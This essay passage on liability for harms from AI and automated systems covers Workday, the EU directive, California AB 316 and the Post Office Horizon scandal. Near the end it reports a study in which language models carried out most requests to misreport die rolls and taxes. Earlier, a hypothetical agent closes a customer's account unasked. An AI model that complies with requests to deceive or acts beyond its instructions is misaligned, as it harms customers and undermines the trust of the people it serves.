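The developer could spend €30,000 on a fix that removes 80 per cent of the errors, and the deployer could spend €60,000 on a review that removes 50 per cent. The last row of the table assumes that the review would also catch half of the errors left after the fix.

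| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Errors left | Loss left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 50 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Developer's fix | €30,000 | 10 | €20,000 | €50,000 |
| Deployer's review | €60,000 | 25 | €50,000 | €110,000 |
| Both | €90,000 | 5 | €10,000 | €100,000 |

The fix costs €30,000 and saves €80,000, while the review costs €10,000 more than it saves. If the developer must pay for the errors, it has a financial reason to make the fix. If the deployer must pay, it could hire the developer to make the fix and still save money. Who is liable would then make little difference to safety. But a small clinic may not know that a fix exists, and a large supplier may be unwilling to negotiate with the clinic.

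The arithmetic does not show who pays for the remaining errors. After the fix, ten people still lose €2,000 each, even though everyone has taken the precautions that were worth their cost. If the law makes people pay only when they have been careless, those ten may get nothing. Under strict liability, the developer would have to compensate them even if it had not been careless.

The total cost also counts every €2,000 loss equally. A tenant who loses that much may miss her rent and lose her home, while a wealthy customer may barely notice. The total also wouldn't show whether all ten remaining errors affected people from one ethnic group. Some harms, such as the exposure of Mrs Okafor's medical notes, have no obvious price, and even a generous price would not give the hospital permission to expose them.

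The answer also depends on figures that are hard to know in advance. If each error cost €3,000, the review would save €75,000 without the fix and would be worth doing. After the fix, it would save only €15,000 and again be a waste of money. The arithmetic also leaves out how long the precautions last. The developer might pay for the fix once, whereas the deployer would have to repeat the review for every batch. But a reviewer might notice a new kind of error that the fix doesn't address.

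The main objection to holding the developer accountable is that the developer may not know or control how others use its product. A company that sells a program for sorting job applications by experience may not expect an employer to use it to choose whom to dismiss. The deployer can also change the settings, enter poor data or ignore warnings. The objection is weaker when the developer designed the product for the use that caused the harm.

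*Mobley v Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, concerns Workday, which supplies software that helps employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He argues that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

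In July 2024, the judge allowed Mobley to sue Workday as the employers' agent, because he alleged that the employers had delegated their traditional task of rejecting applicants to Workday. The agent here is the company, not its program. In May 2025, she let the age discrimination claim go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they mean that a supplier can face a discrimination claim over decisions it attributes to its customers.

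The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes developers strictly liable for some harms. EU countries must apply its rules to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A family could therefore sue the maker of a dose checker if a wrong figure in its table injured their child.

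The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for their work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves give anyone a claim. The directive would not help Mobley, and it would help Mrs Okafor only if the exposure of her notes made her ill. Many automated decisions about loans, jobs and benefits cause only the kinds of harm the directive leaves out.

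### Holding several parties responsible

Often no single party does best on all five criteria. For example, a supplier may sell an inaccurate program, a lender may use it without testing it, and an employee may ignore an obvious mistake. Each had some control and could have acted differently, so each could answer for their own part.

Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a proposal by Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics. They would attribute what an AI system does to the people or organisations behind it, who may include developers, deployers and users, without treating the system as a legal person. To decide whether to treat the system's conduct as intentional, a court would consider how far it went beyond its instructions, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people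 to rely on it, how hard it is to explain, and where people used it. These factors could help a court judge whether to treat a sales program's false statement as deliberate, but the court would still have to decide whether the seller or the software company should answer for it.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) also covers the whole supply chain. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system has not been able to argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* notes that the law does not create strict liability.

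Suppose a bank tells an AI agent to reduce its costs, and the agent closes a customer's account without being asked to. If the customer sues, the law bars the bank from arguing that the agent acted on its own. The bank could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which sounds much like the barred defence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) acknowledged that unpredictable systems make it hard for courts to apply the usual ideas of foreseeability and blame.

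The result may depend on how precisely the bank had to foresee the harm. The bank could have predicted that an agent with a cost target and the power to close accounts might close some that it shouldn't, though it could hardly have predicted that the agent would close this customer's account on a particular day. If courts require only the more general foresight, banks will have little left to gain by blaming the agent. If they require more than that, the responsibility gap could return, because banks could argue that they couldn't have foreseen the specific harm.

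The main objection to sharing responsibility is that each party can blame the others while the injured person waits. A court can limit this problem by making the parties jointly and severally liable, so she can recover the full amount from any of them. Suppose an applicant loses €2,000, and a court finds the developer 70 per cent responsible and the lender 30 per cent. The developer has gone bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, she gets €600. Under joint and several liability, the lender must pay her the full €2,000 and can then try to recover €1,400 from the developer.

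Making the lender pay €1,400 for the developer's mistakes is fairer than leaving the applicant with the loss, at least if the lender had a real choice of supplier. The lender chose the developer, profited from the program and could have asked for proof of insurance, whereas the applicant could do none of these things. The argument does not extend to the employee who signed the refusal, since she probably didn't choose the software or profit much from it.

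### When courts presume that a computer is right

An injured person also needs a way to prove that the system was wrong. The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen without one. In 1999, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who mostly ran these branches as their own small businesses, had to make up shortfalls. If Horizon recorded an £8,000 cash delivery twice, for example, the branch would appear £8,000 short even though nobody had taken any money.

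The Post Office used Horizon's figures to demand money from sub-postmasters and to prosecute them for theft, fraud and false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases brought by the Post Office and other prosecutors. One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. She was pregnant in 2010 when a judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison over an apparent shortfall of about £74,000.

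A legal presumption made such cases harder to defend. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical. Courts then returned to a common-law presumption that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. If the defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable.

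The presumption that a computer was working correctly is sensible for a routine record that nobody has serious reason to doubt, such as the time of a telephone call. But a sub-postmaster could see only her own branch's accounts, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults. To challenge the presumption, she needed evidence that the Post Office, her accuser, held and often did not disclose.

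In December 2019, the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating the shortfalls as real losses and leaving the defendants to show otherwise. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with an Act in May 2024.

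These reforms left the presumption in place, and it was still the law in England in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether and how to change it. The ministry proposed excluding routine material, such as text messages and breath-test readings, from any new rules.

The presumption was only one cause of the scandal, since fair disclosure by the Post Office would have helped many defendants to rebut it. But Horizon had put the sub-postmasters, the people closest to the system, in a moral crumple zone. They lost their savings, their reputations and sometimes their freedom because of figures they could not check. The Post Office had chosen the system and could investigate its faults, so it should have had to show that the figures were reliable before using them against anyone.

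The revised Product Liability Directive does something similar in civil claims against manufacturers. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules put more of the burden of proof on the party with the records, but they would not have protected Misra from prosecution.

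### Asking a machine to cheat

Deployers sometimes say they never told a system to do anything wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how people behave when they can benefit from a machine's dishonesty without explicitly asking for it. In their first experiment, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by overstating the rolls. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report them.

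| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | about 95% |
| A program following rules | Chose the number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program learning from examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | about 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

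In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates were similar among those who did. Participants were least honest when they could leave the method of cheating to the machine. The 15 per cent figure makes the dial look slightly worse than it was, because any setting other than "maximize accuracy" counted as at least partial cheating. But the main findings also held when the researchers measured the reported rolls instead.

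Köbis and colleagues then had participants write instructions in ordinary language for a person or a language model. In the die-roll task, participants were not significantly more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person. In a second task, they reported earnings subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended human agents to declare 85.0 per cent of the income and machines to declare 82.9 per cent.

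The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. People carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Warnings usually reduced these rates. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

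The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer ones may refuse more or less often. The stakes were also small, since a participant could earn at most 60 cents from the die rolls. Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss.

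The experiments mainly support holding accountable the deployer, or an individual user who delegates a task for her own benefit. A manager who sets a sales program to "maximize profit" and doesn't ask how it persuades customers has made a choice, even if she never mentions lying. If the law excused her because she gave no dishonest instruction, it would reward the vague instructions that went with the most cheating in the first two experiments. She should at least have to show that she set limits and checked how the program made sales.

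The results are also a reason to hold developers partly responsible, because developers design the controls and decide which requests their systems refuse. A developer that offers a "maximize profit" setting could make the program refuse to lie at any setting, or have it show the manager what it plans to tell customers before it contacts them. An employee who approves individual sales after the manager has chosen the setting has much less influence over whether the program lies.
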